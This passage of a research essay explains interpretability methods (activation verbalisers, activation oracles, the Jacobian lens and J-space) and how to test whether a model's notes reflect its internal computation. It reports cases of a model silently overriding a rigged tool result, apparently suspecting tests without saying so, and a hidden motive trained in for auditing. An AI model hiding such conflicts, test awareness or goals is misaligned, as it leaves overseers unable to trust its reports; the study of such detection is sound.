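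In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the features for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

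In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The tool was useful even though it invents details, because the researchers could check their suspicion against the training data.

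The tool also helped auditing agents find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, agents with the tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

Recurrence is weaker support than it seems, because activations at neighbouring tokens have much in common and the same verbaliser reads them all, so it could make the same mistake at each one. Šekrst and Geld add that descriptions are hardest to confirm where people most want to use the tool. For example, the descriptions suggest that Claude often suspects it is in a test without writing so. Changing how realistic the test looks changes the descriptions as expected, but a state that only registered artificial formatting would respond in the same way. Technique notes are easier to confirm, because a researcher can observe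 whether the solution follows from a plan to work backwards, such as by starting from 11.

### Asking about an activation instead

*Activation oracles* answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. They are trained on examples in which the surrounding text settles the answer. A researcher can ask an oracle directly about a category, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked why an assistant had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was.

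Asking "Is the model working backwards?" has the same fault as the leading questions that Ericsson and Simon warned against. The question supplies the category, so the model answering it can guess even if it can't find the answer in the activation. An unprompted description that mentions working backwards is better evidence, because nobody suggested the idea.

Introspection adapters, by contrast, are trained additions that let a model report behaviours it has learned. An adapter might reveal that a model tends to recommend working backwards, but that wouldn't show what the model computed on Mia's problem.

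### Words a model is ready to use

The *Jacobian lens* needs no second model to write prose. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. They measure how a small change in an activation at one position would change the final-layer activations there and at every later position. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. Averaging it over positions and over 1,000 texts gives one matrix for each layer:

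$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its last activation into token scores. The words with the highest scores form the description. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to use a word from the activation's effect in one particular context.

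On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Such swaps gave the expected answer on 70% of similar prompts with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with Haiku 4.5. So the lens often finds an intermediate step that the model uses.

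Arithmetic is a closer parallel to technique notes. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list at successively later layers. On Mia's problem, a researcher could look for 22 and then 16 before the model writes 8. Finding them in that order would support the claim that the model undoes the steps. If 22 didn't appear, the result would be harder to interpret, because swapping number words worked poorly in a separate test. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other form.

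### What survives without those words

Adding up a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25, can approximate an activation. Gurnee's team call the set of all such sums the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a large influence on what the model could report. In one test, they had Sonnet 4.5 choose an item, such as a sport, and split its representation of the item into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. When they replaced the J-space part, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, with another item's, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder.

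They also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, sparing words that the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance fell most on problems with an unwritten intermediate step, where accuracy was near zero under the heaviest suppression. It also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems held up considerably better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which fits the view that the written trace serves as working memory.

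Two further experiments show why a word's presence or absence in the lens can mislead. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and changed its word for "hello" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so only some of the tasks depended on the word.

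The reverse happened with the length of a line. The model ended its lines at about the right width while no number appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and changing them changed its answer. The model had been using the line's length in a form that the lens didn't detect.

A note or a trace can therefore at best report the part of the computation that the model can put into words. "Works backwards" might describe that part correctly but miss the processes that carry out each subtraction. The 10% is not a share of the computation, though, because variance measures how much activations differ, not how much the differences matter. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, so it could list "reverse" but has no direction for "undo the last step first".

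The J-space figure of 10% doesn't contradict the FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders. The J-space figure comes from adding up a few word directions, but an autoencoder's reconstructor is a language model. From a description like "a Spanish recipe, just before a list", it can infer a lot about grammar and layout that the description leaves out. A high FVE therefore doesn't show that the model could have reported 60% to 80% of its own state.

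Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, which makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, including speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel but have reservations. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely. They think this has not yet been fully shown for Claude, although later analyses found that its middle layers settle quickly on one reading of an ambiguous word. The J-space also seems to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four in human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap and further analysis suggested about six separate ideas. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within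 a forward pass. A model with no body or lasting memory of events also probably represents itself very differently from the way a person does.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary during an exchange with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the new analyses in response to their questions, so it is more collaborative than an outside review. Their remark about addition is the most relevant to categories of text. Claude said that it had carried the 1, but this account had little to do with how it had reached 95. They suspect that the J-space has the same limitation, though they say this isn't yet well documented. If they are right, even a word found inside the model could be part of its account of a process rather than part of the process itself.

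### Comparing a note with a description

A researcher with an open model and a working verbaliser can still learn something from comparing the two texts, provided that the comparison can fail. For the invented technique notes, the comparison could go as follows.

1. Save the activations at the last few tokens before the model starts its note. Verbalisers sometimes quote the text so far, so at any later token the description might simply repeat the note.
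2. Generate a description at each of these tokens and keep the claims that recur. With five tokens for each of 400 notes, and about 500 tokens per description, this comes to a million tokens of text.
3. Shuffle the descriptions and give them to a coder who sees neither the problem, the note nor the solution. The coder separates claims about the text from claims about what the model is doing, and applies the codebook only to the second kind.
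4. Compare each description's label with the label of its own note, then with the labels of notes from other problems.
5. Edit the claim about the method, turn the edit into a steering vector, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The mismatched notes in the fourth step show how much agreement to expect if a note has no special link to its description. These notes have to come from similar problems. In the invented example, 200 of the 400 problems give a final result and ask for the starting value, and 120 of the 128 "work backwards" notes come from these problems. Suppose the coder labels 110 descriptions from these problems "work backwards", and six from the rest.

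| Each description compared with | Share of labels that agree |
|---|---|
| Its own note | 78.5% |
| Notes from other problems of the same kind | 72% |
| Notes from any of the problems | 58% |

The descriptions seem to have an advantage of about 21 points when compared against notes from any problem, but about 15 of those points arise because both texts reflect the kind of problem. The remaining 6 or so could still be real. Suppose that, among the 200 problems that ask for a starting value, the label appears on 78 of the 120 descriptions whose notes have it (65%) and on 32 of the other 80 (40%). That difference is more than three standard errors.

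Some finer detail of the problems might still explain it. Short chains of arithmetic, for example, could lead both the model to recommend working backwards and the verbaliser to write about reversing steps. In the fifth step, the researcher tests this by taking 100 problems on which the model usually writes a "work backwards" note, changing the recurring claim from reversing the steps to setting up an equation, and steering by the difference while the model writes its notes again. The edit should avoid phrases that an equation note would normally contain, or it may only promote those words, as the mouse edit may have done. If 60 notes still recommended working backwards, compared with 85 after an edit to some irrelevant detail, the state behind the description probably helped to produce the notes. If nothing changed, the description could be wrong, or the tool could be reading the wrong layer.

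To test whether the model uses its notes, the researcher needs another run, leaving each note unchanged and steering at the last token before the solution. If steering changes the notes in the first run but not the solutions in the second, there is still no evidence that the described state guides the model's solutions.
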